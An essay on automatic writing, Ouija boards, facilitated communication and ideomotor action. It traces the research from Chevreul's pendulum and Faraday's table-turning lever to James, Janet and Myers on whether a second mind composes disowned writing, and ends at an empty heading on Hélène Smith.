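# Automatic writing, ideomotor action and producing language without felt authorship

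## Writing that its writer disowns

In automatic writing, the writer reports not controlling the writing, or not knowing what it says until they read it. Chinese mediums practised a form of it by about 1100. In the middle of the nineteenth century it spread through America and Europe with spiritualism, whose followers believed that the dead can send messages to the living. Psychologists now mostly explain the hand's movement by ideomotor action, in which thinking of or expecting a movement produces it without a felt decision to move. This is a good explanation of why the hand moves, but it does less to explain how someone can write pages of connected prose while sincerely believing that somebody else is composing them.

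On 16 March 1926 the Irish medium Geraldine Cummins wrote 1,750 words in an hour and five minutes. The count comes from survivalafterdeath.info, a spiritualist website, so it deserves some caution; the site adds that she normally composed very slowly. Even if the figure is right, it comes to about 27 words a minute, roughly the pace at which an adult can write down a memorised text, so only the composing needs a special explanation. Cummins thought of herself as "a mere listener" while she wrote, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Geraldine Cummins*, an article from the Society for Psychical Research, a British body that has investigated such claims since 1882. The newspaper cable *Spirit Writing* reported her testimony in court that year that she put herself into a dream state and spirit writing then poured from her pen. Psi Encyclopedia adds that she kept some awareness of what was arriving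 and stopped if she disliked the message.

### How the practices work

Cummins used the simplest method. The writer rests a pencil on paper, stops trying to write, and waits. At first the pencil produces little more than scribble. Later the writing may become fluent, and sometimes odd. The encyclopedia entry *Automatic Writing* lists mirror writing, script too small to read without a magnifying glass, and words spelled backwards, such as "latipsoh" for "hospital". Some writers have an impression of the meaning as they write, and others have none.

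Groups began by laying their hands on a light table. One sitter called over the alphabet, and another noted the letter at which the table tilted or a rap sounded. The American journalist Epes Sargent, writing in 1869, found this tedious and described a quicker version in which the sitters fixed a pencil to the table's foot and put paper under it. The planchette was a hand-sized version of that table. Sargent, quoted at length in *William James's Planchette*, a chapter of the book *The Affect Lab*, described a heart-shaped board about seven inches by five, with two legs on casters and a pencil for the third. He stressed that it was so light that "the slightest application of force will move it". This matters for the ideomotor explanation because a push too small for the person to notice is still enough to write with.

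The Ouija board, which a Baltimore company patented in 1891, replaced the pencil with a pointer. Players rest their fingers on the pointer as it slides over a board printed with the alphabet, numerals and the words "yes" and "no". The company's founders claimed that the board had chosen its own name, spelling it out under the hands of the medium Helen Peters Nosworthy. She later acknowledged she had been wearing a locket with a picture of the novelist Ouida at the time.

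In facilitated communication, the supposed author is someone in the room with little or no speech, often an autistic person. A facilitator supports the person's hand, wrist or arm while the person's finger picks out letters on a keyboard or letterboard. In some later variants, the facilitator holds the board instead. Facilitators usually describe their part as steadying the arm or keeping the person's attention on the task.

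Hypnotists produce something similar by instruction. After a procedure meant to bring on hypnosis, the hypnotist puts a pencil in the subject's hand and tells them that the hand will begin to write by itself, perhaps without their knowing what it writes. People who respond strongly to suggestion may then report watching their hand write. This version is easier to study than the others because it need not involve a spirit or a second person.

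### Four questions inside "who wrote this?"

For an ordinary letter, "who wrote this?" has one answer. The practices above split it into four:

- Whose muscles moved the pen, the pointer or the table?
- Whose knowledge and choices fixed what the words say? This person or process is the source of the content.
- Who, if anyone, had the experience of producing these particular words? This experience is felt authorship.
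- Who answers for the text, in the sense of owning it, taking the blame for it or having to stand by it?

An English judge had to decide who owned the copyright in Cummins's scripts. The purported speaker in one long series was Cleophas, a figure from the time of the Apostles who had been dead for nearly 2,000 years (Mathers 2020, *Favourite Cases Cummins v Bond*). Frederick Bligh Bond, an architect with psychical interests, attended many of the sessions, transcribed and punctuated the scripts, and published some of them in a newspaper. Cummins sued for the copyright. She had moved the pen, since the script was in her handwriting, though Bond said that his hand had rested on hers. He also argued that the messages were his because the spirit had addressed them to him.

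Both sides accepted, in the words of the judge, Mr Justice Eve, that "the true originator of all that is found in these documents" was no longer living; Futility Closet's *Dead Letters* (2011) reproduces the passage. Eve wondered why Cleophas spoke archaic English, since one would expect that from a modern writer who had grown up with the King James Bible, and not obviously from a first-century Christian. He did not need to settle this. He found that Cummins's "active cooperation" had helped to turn the messages into modern language, and allowed that this might make her joint author with the spirit. He disclaimed any jurisdiction over the spirit and gave the copyright to Cummins, who denied having composed the text, without deciding who had composed it.

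The table compares the practices on the four questions. Several entries are based on experiments described later, and they give the usual finding rather than covering every case.

| Practice | Whose muscles moved | Whose knowledge fixed the words | Who felt like the author | Who answers for the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil in one person's hand | The writer's | The writer's, including things the writer has forgotten learning | Nobody present; the writer credits a spirit or a hidden part of the self | The writer, in *Cummins v Bond* |
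| Tilting table or shared planchette | The sitters', in shares nobody can feel | One or more of the sitters' | Nobody present; each sitter credits a spirit or suspects the others | No settled answer |
| Ouija board | The players' | The players', sometimes jointly | Nobody present, as a rule | No settled answer |
| Facilitated communication | Largely the facilitator's, where tests could tell | The facilitator's, in nearly all controlled tests | Not the facilitator, who credits the other person | In dispute; schools, families and courts have treated the words as the disabled person's |
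| Hypnotic suggestion that the hand will write | The subject's | The subject's, within whatever theme the hypnotist sets | Nobody; the subject reports that the hand does it | Open: the hypnotist asked for the writing and the subject supplied it |

Facilitated communication is unlike the other practices because the supposed author is a living person whose own wishes may differ from the typed text. In the other practices, the supposed author is dead or a hidden part of the writer, and cannot object. Attributing the writing to the wrong author therefore does more harm in facilitated communication than at a séance.

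### The missing feeling

The sense of agency is the experience of starting and controlling an action. The sense of ownership is the experience that a moving limb or a passing thought is one's own, whether or not one controls it. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher made this distinction standard in 2000. If someone shoves you, for example, you feel your own body moving but do not feel that you moved it. Most automatic writers feel this way about the writing hand. Sidney Dean, an American who described his own scripts in a letter to the psychologist William James, reported that the writing was "in my own hand, but the dictation not of my own mind and will". The poet Fernando Pessoa gave a stranger account, saying that he felt "owned by something else" and that his right arm seemed to rise without his willing it.

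There are two main explanations for why people can lack a sense of agency over writing that their own brain produces. They disagree about when this sense arises and what it is made from.

According to the comparator account, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict how the movement will look and feel. If the signals that come back from the eyes, skin and joints match the prediction, the act feels like one's own; if they do not, it feels like something that happened. The same mechanism would explain why people can hardly tickle themselves. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert tested this in 1999 with a robot that passed the movements of a person's left hand on to their right palm, and the longer the robot delayed the touch, the more it tickled. The account fits a shared planchette. With several people's fingers on the light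 board, it seldom goes exactly where any one person's push would have sent it, so everyone gets a mismatch. One person writing alone with a pencil is harder to explain. Writing legibly at Cummins's speed requires good predictions of every stroke, so the comparison must be succeeding at some level. A defender of the account has to say either that the mismatch concerns the words and not the strokes, or that the successful prediction never reaches awareness.

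The theory of retrospective inference gives the motor system a much smaller role. It holds that people work out after the event whether they caused something, from cues such as whether they had the thought beforehand and whether anyone else could have done it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the best-known version. A sitter at a séance remembers no thought of the word before the pointer spelled it, expects to be passive, and can attribute the word to a spirit, so "it wasn't me" is a reasonable conclusion, though a false one. Automatic writers often describe the strangeness as immediate, with no reasoning in it. That may not be a serious problem for the theory, since fast inferences rarely feel like inferences, but it makes the theory harder to test by asking people.

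The two accounts differ on what would restore the feeling of authorship. If the comparator account is right, changing the timing or direction of the feedback should change the sense of agency, and telling people a different story about who is responsible should not. If people infer their agency, a different story should be enough, even if the movement stays the same. Many researchers now suspect that both processes contribute, in proportions that vary with the situation. That seems plausible for the séance room, where the feedback and the story are both unusual, so automatic writing alone can't show which account is right.

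### Reading one's own hand

Writers who disown what they write lack the feeling of authorship, and they also lack the ordinary ability to say what they are writing without looking. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), called this kind of knowledge "knowledge without observation" and used writing as one of her examples. She pointed out that she could write with her eyes shut and still say what she was writing, and that what she said would almost always match what was on the paper. Her eyes helped her keep the line straight and would show her if the pen had run dry, but she did not find out from them what she was writing.

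An automatic writer who has no impression of what the text means has to find out by reading it. Frederic Myers, a classicist and a founder of the Society for Psychical Research, discussed an extreme case in an 1884 paper, in which a writer's hand produced an anagram that he then had to unravel. The Society's *Mental Mediumship and Cross Correspondences* summarises the paper. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, and that the question is refused if the person knew of the act only by observing it. On that test, the writer did not write the anagram intentionally. He did intentionally sit down with a pencil and let it run, since Anscombe held that the same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Cummins had more control, because she could stop when she disliked a message. She let the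 text stand, which gives some reason for holding her answerable for it, whoever she thought was dictating.

Her case also differs from the anagram writer's in what she knew. Like a secretary taking dictation, a listener who writes down what she hears knows without looking at the page which words her hand is forming, but she doesn't know that she is making them up. Myers thought that the messages come from a deeper layer of the writer's own personality and surface "ready-made and full-blown", with no perception of how they were put together. He was describing something real, but it is less peculiar to automatic writing than it sounds, since few people can observe how their ordinary sentences are put together either. The words mostly just come, and the speaker accepts them. So being unable to observe the composing can't be what separates the medium from someone writing a letter. The explanation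 has to lie in why the letter-writer accepts the words as hers and the medium does not.

### Sincere disowning and fraud

All of this assumes that the writer is sincere, and many have not been. The medium Pierre Keeler, who was known for using conjurors' tricks, produced a written message supposedly from Abraham Lincoln. Joe Nickell, an investigator of paranormal claims, compared it with Lincoln's handwriting and found no resemblance. According to the Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *Automatic Speaking and Writing, 1905*, the exposure of so many frauds helped turn psychical researchers towards automatic writing, which they could watch under any conditions they chose.

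Watching a medium write rules out cruder methods, such as swapping in a slip of paper prepared beforehand, but not simply writing the message and then denying it. Checking the content doesn't help much either, because a message that gets Lincoln's handwriting wrong refutes the claim about Lincoln but leaves open whether the medium believed it. Character references are weaker still. The physicist Oliver Lodge credited Cummins with "transparent honesty", in a tribute that stands above Cummins's *The Lines of Communication*, but he was a convinced spiritualist, and his opinion was not a test of her honesty. Cummins also had a financial motive, since she claimed that Bond had agreed to give her a third of the profits, though people with motives are often sincere.

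Better evidence comes from situations in which a cheat and a sincere person would behave differently. In 1853, Michael Faraday gave table-turners a pointer that showed them when their own hands were pushing, and the pushing stopped, which suggests they had not known about it before. In message-passing tests, the facilitator does not know what the other person has been shown or asked. A cheat would have good reason to avoid such a test or type something vague, but many facilitators took part willingly and confidently typed the answer to the question that only they had seen. Hypnosis researchers sometimes tell one group to fake and compare them with the other participants. None of these methods gives direct access to anyone's experience, and a clever enough fraud could probably get past any one of them.

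The distinction matters because a fraud has no missing feeling of authorship to explain. If Cummins had drafted the Cleophas scripts at home and performed them in the evening, all four questions would have the same answer, and the comparator account and retrospective inference would not be needed. If she was sincere, her denial is good evidence about her experience but very poor evidence about where the content came from. Believers wrongly infer from a medium's evident honesty that the spirit is real, and sceptics, having shown that there was no spirit, wrongly conclude that the medium lied. Sincerity can also make a mistake worse, because a facilitator who really believes that a disabled person has typed an accusation will repeat it to the police in good faith and will be convincing.

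## Pendulums and turning tables, 1833 to 1853

The evidence that a hand can push without its owner knowing goes back to the pendulum, a simpler object than the planchette. People who try to hold a weight still on a thread often see it start to swing, and around 1800 many of them believed that the swing revealed something about whatever lay beneath it. In 1808 a Strasbourg professor named Gerboin and several physicists published a book attributing the swing to a new force. The French chemist Michel-Eugène Chevreul investigated it in 1812 but published nothing until 1833, when his friend the physicist André-Marie Ampère persuaded him to describe his work in an open letter. Spitz and Marcuard (2001) published the first full English translation of the letter in *Chevreul's Report on the Mysterious Oscillations of the Hand-Held Pendulum*.

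### Chevreul's pendulum

An enthusiast had made Chevreul a pendulum from an iron ring and a hemp thread. It swung when he held it over a trough of mercury, an anvil and several animals. He reasoned that if certain substances set the ring moving, others might screen it, so he slid a pane of glass or a cake of resin between the ring and the mercury. The swings shrank and then stopped, and they returned when the glass was removed. This happened many times, whoever was holding the glass. He admitted that if he had stopped there, he would have had no reason to doubt the divining rod.

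People had assured Chevreul that the arm played no part, so he tested this by resting his right arm on a wooden support that he could slide between his shoulder and his hand. The ring swung less as the support came closer to his hand, and it stopped when the support braced the fingers holding the thread. When he slid the support back towards his shoulder, the ring swung again. Chevreul suspected that a muscular movement he could not feel was causing the swing. He also vaguely remembered being in an odd state while his eyes followed the ring. When he tried again with his arm free, he noticed a "tendency toward movement" in himself that seemed involuntary and was more satisfied as the arcs widened.

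That made him wonder what would happen if he couldn't see. An assistant blindfolded him while the ring was swinging over the mercury, and the swing soon weakened. Sliding the glass or resin underneath no longer affected it noticeably. After the ring stopped, he held it over the mercury for another quarter of an hour while someone inserted and removed the screens several times without telling him, and it did not start swinging again.

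The blindfold trial is much stronger than the trial with the braced arm. A believer in the new force could say that bracing the arm had blocked its flow. But when Chevreul was blindfolded, the mercury, the glass and the free arm were all still present, and only what he knew had changed. The glass had affected the pendulum only because he knew it was there. However, the swing was already feeble when the screens went in, and Chevreul gave no measurements and reported mainly on himself. He added one other case, a general who found the influence of sight contrary to all his ideas. The general set a pendulum swinging, covered his eyes for a few minutes, and was dumbfounded to find its ring motionless when he looked again.

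Chevreul argued that a slight, unfelt movement of the arm starts the pendulum, and that seeing it move then draws the arm into larger movements. The effect is so weak that merely wondering whether something will stop the pendulum is enough to stop it. He compared the process to a bowler leaning in the direction he wants the ball to go. The effect also required what the mesmerists called faith. Once he had worked out the cause, he tried several times to make the pendulum swing again and never could.

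A pendulum can build up a large swing from small pushes. A ring on a 25-centimetre thread takes about a second to swing out and back, and if the fingers move to and fro at the same rate, each push adds to the last. Ignoring friction, each full swing carries the ring farther to either side by π times the distance that the fingers stray from the centre. If they stray by half a millimetre, the ring will be swinging three centimetres to either side after about twenty seconds. Cantergi, Awasthi and Friedman (2021), in *Moving objects by imagination*, recorded the movements with a motion-capture system and found that the illusion occurs when the fingers oscillate close to the pendulum's natural frequency. Whether it worked depended on how much the fingers moved and on the length of the thread. So Chevreul was right about where the motion came from, and the build-up of small pushes explains how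 a movement too small to feel could visibly swing the ring.

### Carpenter's ideo-motor reflex

The British physiologist William Carpenter named ideomotor action in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London on 12 March 1852, *On the influence of suggestion in modifying and directing muscular movement*. The lecture dealt with electro-biology, a kind of stage hypnotism in which volunteers seemed unable to resist the performer's suggestions. Carpenter wanted to explain it by the known laws of the nervous system. A blog reprinted the theoretical part in 2017 under a modern title, *Ideo-motor Phenomenon and the Ouija Board*, though Ouija boards were not sold until the 1890s.

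Carpenter started from reflexes. Some, such as breathing and swallowing, run through the spinal cord and need no sensation. Others, such as starting at a loud noise or blinking at a flash, happen only if the person feels the stimulus, and he assigned these to the sensory centres between the spinal cord and the cerebrum. He thought an impression normally travels upwards through these levels, producing sensations, then ideas, emotions and reasoning, before the will makes the final decision. If something interrupts it, the impression acts "in a transverse direction" and produces a movement from whatever level it has reached. Carpenter thought this explained why a person with a damaged spinal cord has violent reflexes in the legs, and why someone lost in thought can walk along a street without noticing it.

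Carpenter saw no reason why the cerebrum should be an exception. If an idea arises while the will is "in abeyance", as in reverie, sleepwalking or electro-biology, it may produce a movement directly, without a decision or any emotion. This is the ideo-motor reflex, which Carpenter used to explain the movements of the divining rod and of weights hanging from the finger. In his account, the performer is in a state of "expectant attention", in which the will is temporarily withdrawn from the muscles and anticipating a result prompts the movements that produce it. James Braid, the Manchester doctor who pioneered hypnotism, thought he deserved some of the credit. In *James Braid to Faraday*, a letter of August 1853, he wrote that Carpenter had taken up his views of hypnotic phenomena, though he thought Carpenter had done him justice.

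Carpenter claimed that expecting a movement can produce it without a decision, and this has held up well. His explanation, that the will has been suspended, is weaker. A table-turner chooses to sit down, keeps her hands in place for half an hour and can get up whenever she likes, so her will is hardly suspended in general. Carpenter could answer that it is suspended only for the muscles that do the pushing. But this adds little to the observation that she did not decide to push, and physiologists have since given up the idea that a nervous current turns sideways when it is blocked.

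The comparison with reflexes also doesn't explain why Chevreul failed to notice his arm moving at all. People don't decide to sneeze, but they know that they have sneezed and don't attribute it to a spirit. An explanation of the pendulum therefore has to cover both why the movement happens without a decision and why the person doesn't notice it. Carpenter addressed the first question, and the best early evidence on the second came from Michael Faraday.

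### Faraday's tables

Table-turning reached Britain in the spring of 1853, and people wrote to Faraday, the country's best-known experimental physicist, about it. *John Allen to Faraday*, sent from a Shropshire vicarage on 16 May, describes seven or eight people standing round a small table after taking off their rings, watches and chains. Allen expected table-moving to rank "among the most astonishing discoveries of this age". The next day, in *William Edward Hickson to Faraday*, Hickson asked whether a new discovery in dynamics was at hand, but reported that three people had sat at a small work table for an hour and a quarter with no result. *F.W.M. to Faraday*, written in June, defends the popular theory that electricity moved the tables. Faraday had reportedly said that the body does not hold enough electricity to do this. F.W.M. suggested that the body might replenish its charge as electricity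 passed into the wood, which would explain why sitters had to wait twenty minutes or half an hour.

Faraday published his answer in a letter dated 28 June, *Faraday to the Editor of the Times*. He wrote that he had not needed experiments to make up his own mind, but that people kept misquoting him and asking for his opinion. He thought the sitters moved the table by "a quasi involuntary muscular action". He added "quasi" because with many people the effect followed the wish or will.

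Faraday first tied together a bundle of plates that included sandpaper, glass, clay, tinfoil, cardboard, rubber, wood and resinous cement, and put it on the table under a sitter's hands. The table turned as before. He got the same result with different substances and different people. This was evidence against the electrical theory, since any charge flowing from the hands into the table would have had to pass through glass, rubber and resin. But the main purpose was to show sitters that the table still turned with these materials under their hands, so they could not later complain that the materials in his apparatus had blocked the effect.

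Faraday then tested whether the table was moving the hands or the hands were moving the table. The sitter's hands rested on a piece of cardboard that could slip across the table. A light lever pivoted on the table, with its short arm attached to a pin in the cardboard and its long arm sticking out as a pointer. Suppose the sitter wants the table to go left. If the table moves first, it carries the pivot with it and the pointer moves left. If the hands move first, they push the short arm left and the pointer swings right. If neither moves, the pointer stays where it is. This was a good experiment because the two explanations predicted pointer movements in opposite directions.

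The pointer wavered when it was hidden or the sitters looked away, although they believed they were pressing straight down. Even when the table stayed still, their hands exerted a net force in the direction they wanted it to go. In a fuller account in the *Athenaeum* on 2 July, Faraday also described a stack of cards joined by pellets of soft cement, with a pencil line across their overlapping edges. After the table had moved, the line showed that the upper cards had travelled further than the lower ones, so the hands had moved ahead of the table. He later improved the lever by putting glass rollers between two small boards held together with rubber bands, with an upright stalk of hay to show any slippage.

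Faraday also thought sitters did not notice their own pushing because constant pressure during the long wait left their fingers "stiff, numb, and insensible", so the sideways push could grow large enough to shift the table without their feeling it. Once the sitters could see the pointer and recognized that it accurately showed whether they were pressing straight down or at a slant, the table stopped turning without anyone correcting their hands, even though they went on "earnestly desiring motion" until they were exhausted.

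Sight had the opposite effect on Chevreul, whose pendulum swung more when he could see it. He was watching the ring, which moved as he expected but gave him no information about his arm, while Faraday's sitters were watching a pointer that showed only what their hands were doing. On the comparator account, the sitters' numb fingers had deprived the brain of the feedback it checks, and the pointer replaced that feedback. Retrospective inference can also explain the pointer's effect, since a sitter who sees it swing has an obvious reason to conclude that she is pushing. The sitters stopped pushing when they could see the pointer, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have felt responsible for the table's movement if they had continued.

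### What the lever proved

Faraday showed that his sitters were unknowingly pushing sideways in the direction they wanted the table to go. He also showed that the table stopped when the pushing stopped, so their push was necessary for the movement. He did not measure how large the force became or compare it with the force needed to turn a table, and in the *Times* he did not say how many sitters or trials there were. Still, the consistent halt makes it hard to see what another force would have contributed.

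The Spectator of 2 July called this the probable solution, but pointed out that people had been talking of "unconscious muscular action" for some weeks. Faraday's contribution was an instrument that let anyone who doubted the explanation check their own hands. He left it on show at an instrument-maker's shop in Regent Street.

One objection was that the cardboard might be moving first and dragging the hands and table with it. Faraday answered that the cardboard could be replaced with thin paper, then with the end of the lever itself, and in principle with the skin of the fingers. If that skin were the source of the movement, a person holding their hands out in the air ought to be pulled around the room. This is a good argument, but not further experimental evidence.

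Believers also said that sceptics spoil the effect. This is true, and Chevreul had said so himself, so the failure of tables to turn for doubters does not show whether the cause is a spirit that requires faith or muscle movements that depend on expectation. The hidden pointer is better evidence, because it registered pushing just when Faraday's sitters looked away from it, and they had not lost their faith at those moments. A spirit could withdraw whenever people can see what their hands are doing, but its effects would then look exactly like those of an unnoticed push.

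Reports of tables that moved with nobody touching them would be a more serious challenge to Faraday's explanation, because unconscious pushing could not account for them. Psi Encyclopedia's *Table turning* describes several. In 1853 Count Agénor de Gasparin reported from Valleyres in Switzerland that a table weighed down with buckets of sand and heavy stones had lifted several times before breaking apart. The following year the Geneva physicist Marc Thury reported that a piano had moved by itself near a young boy who was not strong enough to shift it. The American chemist Robert Hare used measuring apparatus to test another boy and concluded that he was not faking. If these reports were accurate, Faraday's explanation would be incomplete, though still correct for the sitters he tested. But they depend on how well the investigators watched. In 1897 the psychical researcher Frank Podmore wrote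 of the Swiss table experiments that a sitter could have used a knee without much risk of being caught, since Thury could not watch the top and the underside of the table at once. No later investigator has demonstrated such an effect in a way that others can reproduce, so the reports give little reason to suppose that any force other than the sitters' own muscles was involved.

### James's wider theory

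Psychologists now use the word "ideomotor" for much more than the reflex Carpenter described. William James argued that ideas also lead to action in ordinary voluntary behaviour. He wrote that there is "no room for any third intermediate principle" called the will between the idea and the act. In the modern version of his theory, people learn which sensations follow from which movements, and the link works in both directions, so imagining the sensation of a lifted arm helps to send the command that lifts it. Carpenter thought that the will normally controls movement and ideas take over when it lapses, whereas James thought that ideas always control movement and the higher centres mostly hold them back.

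James's theory allows a conflicting idea to block a movement, which helps with an awkward fact about Faraday's sitters. When they could see the pointer, they still had the idea of the table turning and still badly wanted it to turn, but nothing moved. If an idea were enough to cause a movement, the table should have turned. James could say that the pointer made the sitters aware that they were breaking the rule to press only downwards, and that this conflicting idea blocked the push. That is a sensible answer, but it makes the theory harder to test, because when a critic finds an idea without a movement, James's defenders can always say that something inhibited it. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike dismissed as magical superstition the notion that an idea produces the act it resembles.

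Much of the recent evidence concerns the expected effects of actions. For instance, people are quicker to make a soft or a forceful key press when it produces a tone of matching loudness. This suggests that they represent the tone before they press, as James's theory predicts. Shin, Choe and Kwon (2023), in *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory*, objected that such results have other explanations. Matching feedback might help people perform better, and a stimulus might prompt a response without any idea in between. They also thought that rigorous evidence that an idea alone drives a movement was still lacking, despite the stories about pendulums and Ouija boards.

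Their own experiment tried to separate the idea from the stimulus. They showed 22 students a grey square accompanied by a tone, lasting either 100 or 150 milliseconds, and asked them to press one key if it was long and another if it was short. They did not say how long to hold the key down, and the students did not know that the computer was recording this. They excluded one student who gave the same answer every time. The others held the key for 132 milliseconds on average when they correctly answered "long" and 111 when they correctly answered "short". When they answered wrongly, they tended to press longer for short stimuli they had judged long than for long stimuli they had judged short, but this difference was not statistically significant. After a second version with six durations, the researchers concluded that the category mattered far more than the actual length of the stimulus.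 Judgements of brightness, which have no obvious counterpart in a key press, had no such effect.

So the thought "long" made the students hold the key longer without intending to. The difference was only 21 milliseconds in a small group, and a tone also sounded for as long as they held the correct key, so some of them may have been echoing what they had just heard. More importantly, the students had already decided to press the key. The idea changed the length of a deliberate movement, but the experiment does not show that an idea can start a movement by itself, let alone that all voluntary movements begin this way.

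The evidence for Carpenter's phenomenon is better than the evidence for James's theory of voluntary action, because Faraday and Cantergi's group both detected people producing the movement. Their results don't settle how the idea gets to the muscle, and accepting them doesn't require James's theory. Critics of the theory sometimes appear to threaten the explanation of séances, and its supporters sometimes cite the planchette as evidence, but the theory and the explanation could each be true without the other.

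### Where the words come from

Faraday's sitters needed to share only one idea, such as that the table would go left. Spelling out a message takes many more choices, since each letter is one of 26 and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty letters, nearly all of them gibberish. Expectation can explain part of this. Once the tilts have given H, E, A, V and E, everyone at the table expects an N, and a slight push from each of them at the right moment will supply it. It is less obvious who chose the H, and Ouija experiments of the past two decades have studied this question by recording where players look and how their joint predictions develop.

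In a footnote about a dowser searching for a spring, Chevreul came close to the question of where a message's content comes from. An honest man who is not blindfolded may see lush grass and associate it with water, and the rod dips without his knowing why. His own knowledge determines the message, but he does not realise that he has used it. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a rod or table could give a correct answer that surprises the person touching it. Carpenter went further, claiming that even "intellectual operations" could run automatically while the will was suspended. If so, a sitter's mind might compose a sentence as well as push a table, but he offered no test of this in the lecture, and he mostly named the phenomenon without explaining it.

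A believer can accept everything Faraday found with the lever and still say that a spirit was working through the sitters' muscles, which is roughly what mediums with pencils had always said. Testing this claim requires looking at what the messages contain. Allan Kardec, who founded the French branch of the movement, argued that some of them must come from an outside intelligence because they gave information that nobody in the group knew. That would be good evidence if anyone could establish it, but the sitters' word is not enough. They were sincere but mistaken about what their hands were doing, and people are probably no better at listing everything they have ever read or overheard.

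## Automatic writing and the idea of a second mind, 1884 to 1976

An expectant sitter can push a table and make it turn without knowing it. A written answer to a question is harder to explain, because somebody has to understand the question, choose a reply and put it into words. In the 1880s several investigators met people who wrote sensible replies while talking about something else, and who said afterwards that they knew nothing about what they had written. If the person talking had not composed the reply, it seemed natural to suppose that a second stream of thought had composed it.

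### Hands that answered questions

William James described one such writer in "Notes on Automatic Writing" (1889). A healthy student of twenty-one sat with his right hand on a planchette and his face buried in the crook of his left arm. James pricked the back of the right hand several times with a pin, and the student gave no sign of feeling it. Two pricks on the left hand made him pull it away and ask what James was doing. The first legible words from the planchette were "You hurt me". James later pricked the right hand again, quite hard, and the next script told him to stop. The student laughed and thought the words referred to the two pricks on his left hand, the only ones he had felt.

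James took cases like this as evidence that sensations missing from a person's ordinary consciousness can belong to a split-off part of it. But the student's own explanation is a serious alternative. The two pricks he felt are enough to explain a complaint, and the people in the room had read the earlier scripts aloud in front of him. The case would be stronger if James had pricked only the right hand and the script had given the correct number of pricks. Similar numbness was reported in other automatic writers. The encyclopedia entry *Automatic Writing* records that the medium Elizabeth d'Esperance could pinch her writing hand without pain, and that the French psychologist Alfred Binet confirmed a partial loss of feeling in such hands by mechanical means.

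Edmund Gurney, a colleague of Myers in the Society for Psychical Research, used hypnosis to control what the hand would write. He told a hypnotised man to write that it had begun snowing again, and then woke him. The man wrote "It has begun snowing" with his hand on a planchette, apparently without knowing it. Gurney had supplied the content, so its source was known. The result shows that a person can remember a sentence and write it down while sincerely denying all knowledge of it, but not that anything in the man composed a sentence, because he only had to shorten the one he had heard.

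Pierre Janet was a philosophy teacher in Le Havre when he did the work for *L'Automatisme psychologique* (1889), mostly with women diagnosed as hysterical, a label doctors then gave to patients with paralyses, numbness or gaps in memory for which they could find no injury. He would wait until a patient he called Lucie was deep in conversation with somebody else, then stand behind her and speak quietly. She did not turn round or seem to hear him, but if he put a pencil in her hand and asked a question, she wrote an answer and went on talking. On another occasion he told her under hypnosis to multiply 739 by 42 when he gave a signal. After she woke, her right hand wrote out the figures and finished the sum while she told him, without a break, how she had spent her day.

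Janet also asked, on paper, who was answering him, and the reply was someone other than Lucie. He suggested that this person should have a name and, after some reluctance, got "Adrienne". He candidly reported that the character became more definite once she had a name. This weakens his case, because he had proposed a second person to a highly suggestible patient and then found one. *Automatic Writing* notes that personalities produced by hypnosis sometimes cling to their invented names and refuse to admit that they are parts of the writer, which an investigator could easily mistake for independence.

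### Dissociation and the subliminal self

Janet explained automatic writing as a symptom of dissociation, which he called *désagrégation*. He thought that a healthy mind constantly binds its sensations, memories and movements into one personal consciousness, and that this takes effort. Someone weakened by illness or shock can bind only some of them. The rest can join up to form a smaller consciousness, which may hear a whispered question, move a pencil and remember what it has written. This accounts for both the numb hand and the disowned script, because the talking patient's personal consciousness no longer includes the hand's sensations or movements.

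Myers thought Janet had described only unhealthy cases of something everyone has. He argued for a "subliminal" self, below the threshold of ordinary awareness. He regarded the everyday self as the part of a much larger personality that suited the demands of ordinary life. The rest held forgotten memories, the raw material of genius and, he believed, telepathic powers. In *Motor Automatism*, he grouped automatic writing with seeing phantoms, so that a message from below the threshold could emerge as a movement in one person and a vision in another.

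The telepathic part of Myers's theory needed a different sort of evidence. *Automatic Writing* cites the case of P. H. Newnham, a clergyman whose wife's hand wrote replies to questions of his that she had neither heard nor seen. If the account were true, some of the content would have come from another living mind. But the account came from the couple themselves, and Newnham, who knew the questions, could have given a good deal away without meaning to. The idea of a subliminal self did not depend on telepathy, and most psychologists who borrowed it from Myers left telepathy out.

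Investigators could test the disagreement between Janet and Myers. If automatic writing is a symptom, as Janet held, healthy people should not readily produce it. James's student was already hard to reconcile with that view. In his 1890 article on Janet's work, quoted in Psi Encyclopedia's *William James*, James claimed only that "in certain persons at least" consciousness may divide into parts that coexist and ignore each other.

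### Composing without a second consciousness

Physiologists had a simpler account before either of them wrote. *"Automatism" and the emergence of dynamic psychiatry*, a history of this dispute, describes how these physiologists used reflexes of the brain to explain everything from compulsive acts to the composing of symphonies. Carpenter called the process "unconscious cerebration". His everyday evidence was the forgotten name that comes to mind an hour after one has stopped trying to remember it. Some mental process continued in the meantime, and nobody supposes that a second person carried it out.

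This undermines the most natural argument for a second mind, that coherent writing must come from a thinker who is aware of composing it. The coherence of a script, like that of ordinary speech, is evidence only that a brain capable of forming sentences produced it, and the writer's own brain can do that. Defenders of a second mind therefore need signs that the writing belongs to an organised system with its own memories and purposes, running separately from the one that is talking.

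Memory offers one test of whether Lucie had a second mind. If "Adrienne" could say on Tuesday what she had written on Monday, and Lucie could not, that would suggest two separate memory stores. It would also fit a single store that a patient can reach in one frame of mind and not in another, as people may find when they try to recall a drunken evening. Interference is a better test. Multiplying 739 by 42 and describing one's day are both demanding, so doing them together should impair both if a single system does both, and neither if two systems run independently. Janet listened for pauses in Lucie's talk, a crude measure of interference, and psychologists did not time both halves of such a task until many decades later.

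Later testimony is weak evidence for a conscious second self. A patient may say under hypnosis that some part of her was aware all along, as volunteers did in the 1970s for the American psychologist Ernest Hilgard, who called that part the "hidden observer". But she is saying it to an investigator who hopes to hear it. No behavioural test can show directly that the second system, if there is one, has experiences. A conscious second self with a sore hand would write "You hurt me", but so would a brain that turned pain signals into a sentence without any experience.

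The writer's own denial is similarly hard to interpret. Someone who says "I knew nothing about it" may have written unconsciously, with no experience of the writing at all. She may instead have been dimly aware of the writing but, because she wasn't attending to it, taken in little of what the words meant. Or she may have been fully aware of every word and forgotten each one a moment later. An investigator who asks only at the end will probably get the same answer in all three cases.

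### Hélène Smith's Martian

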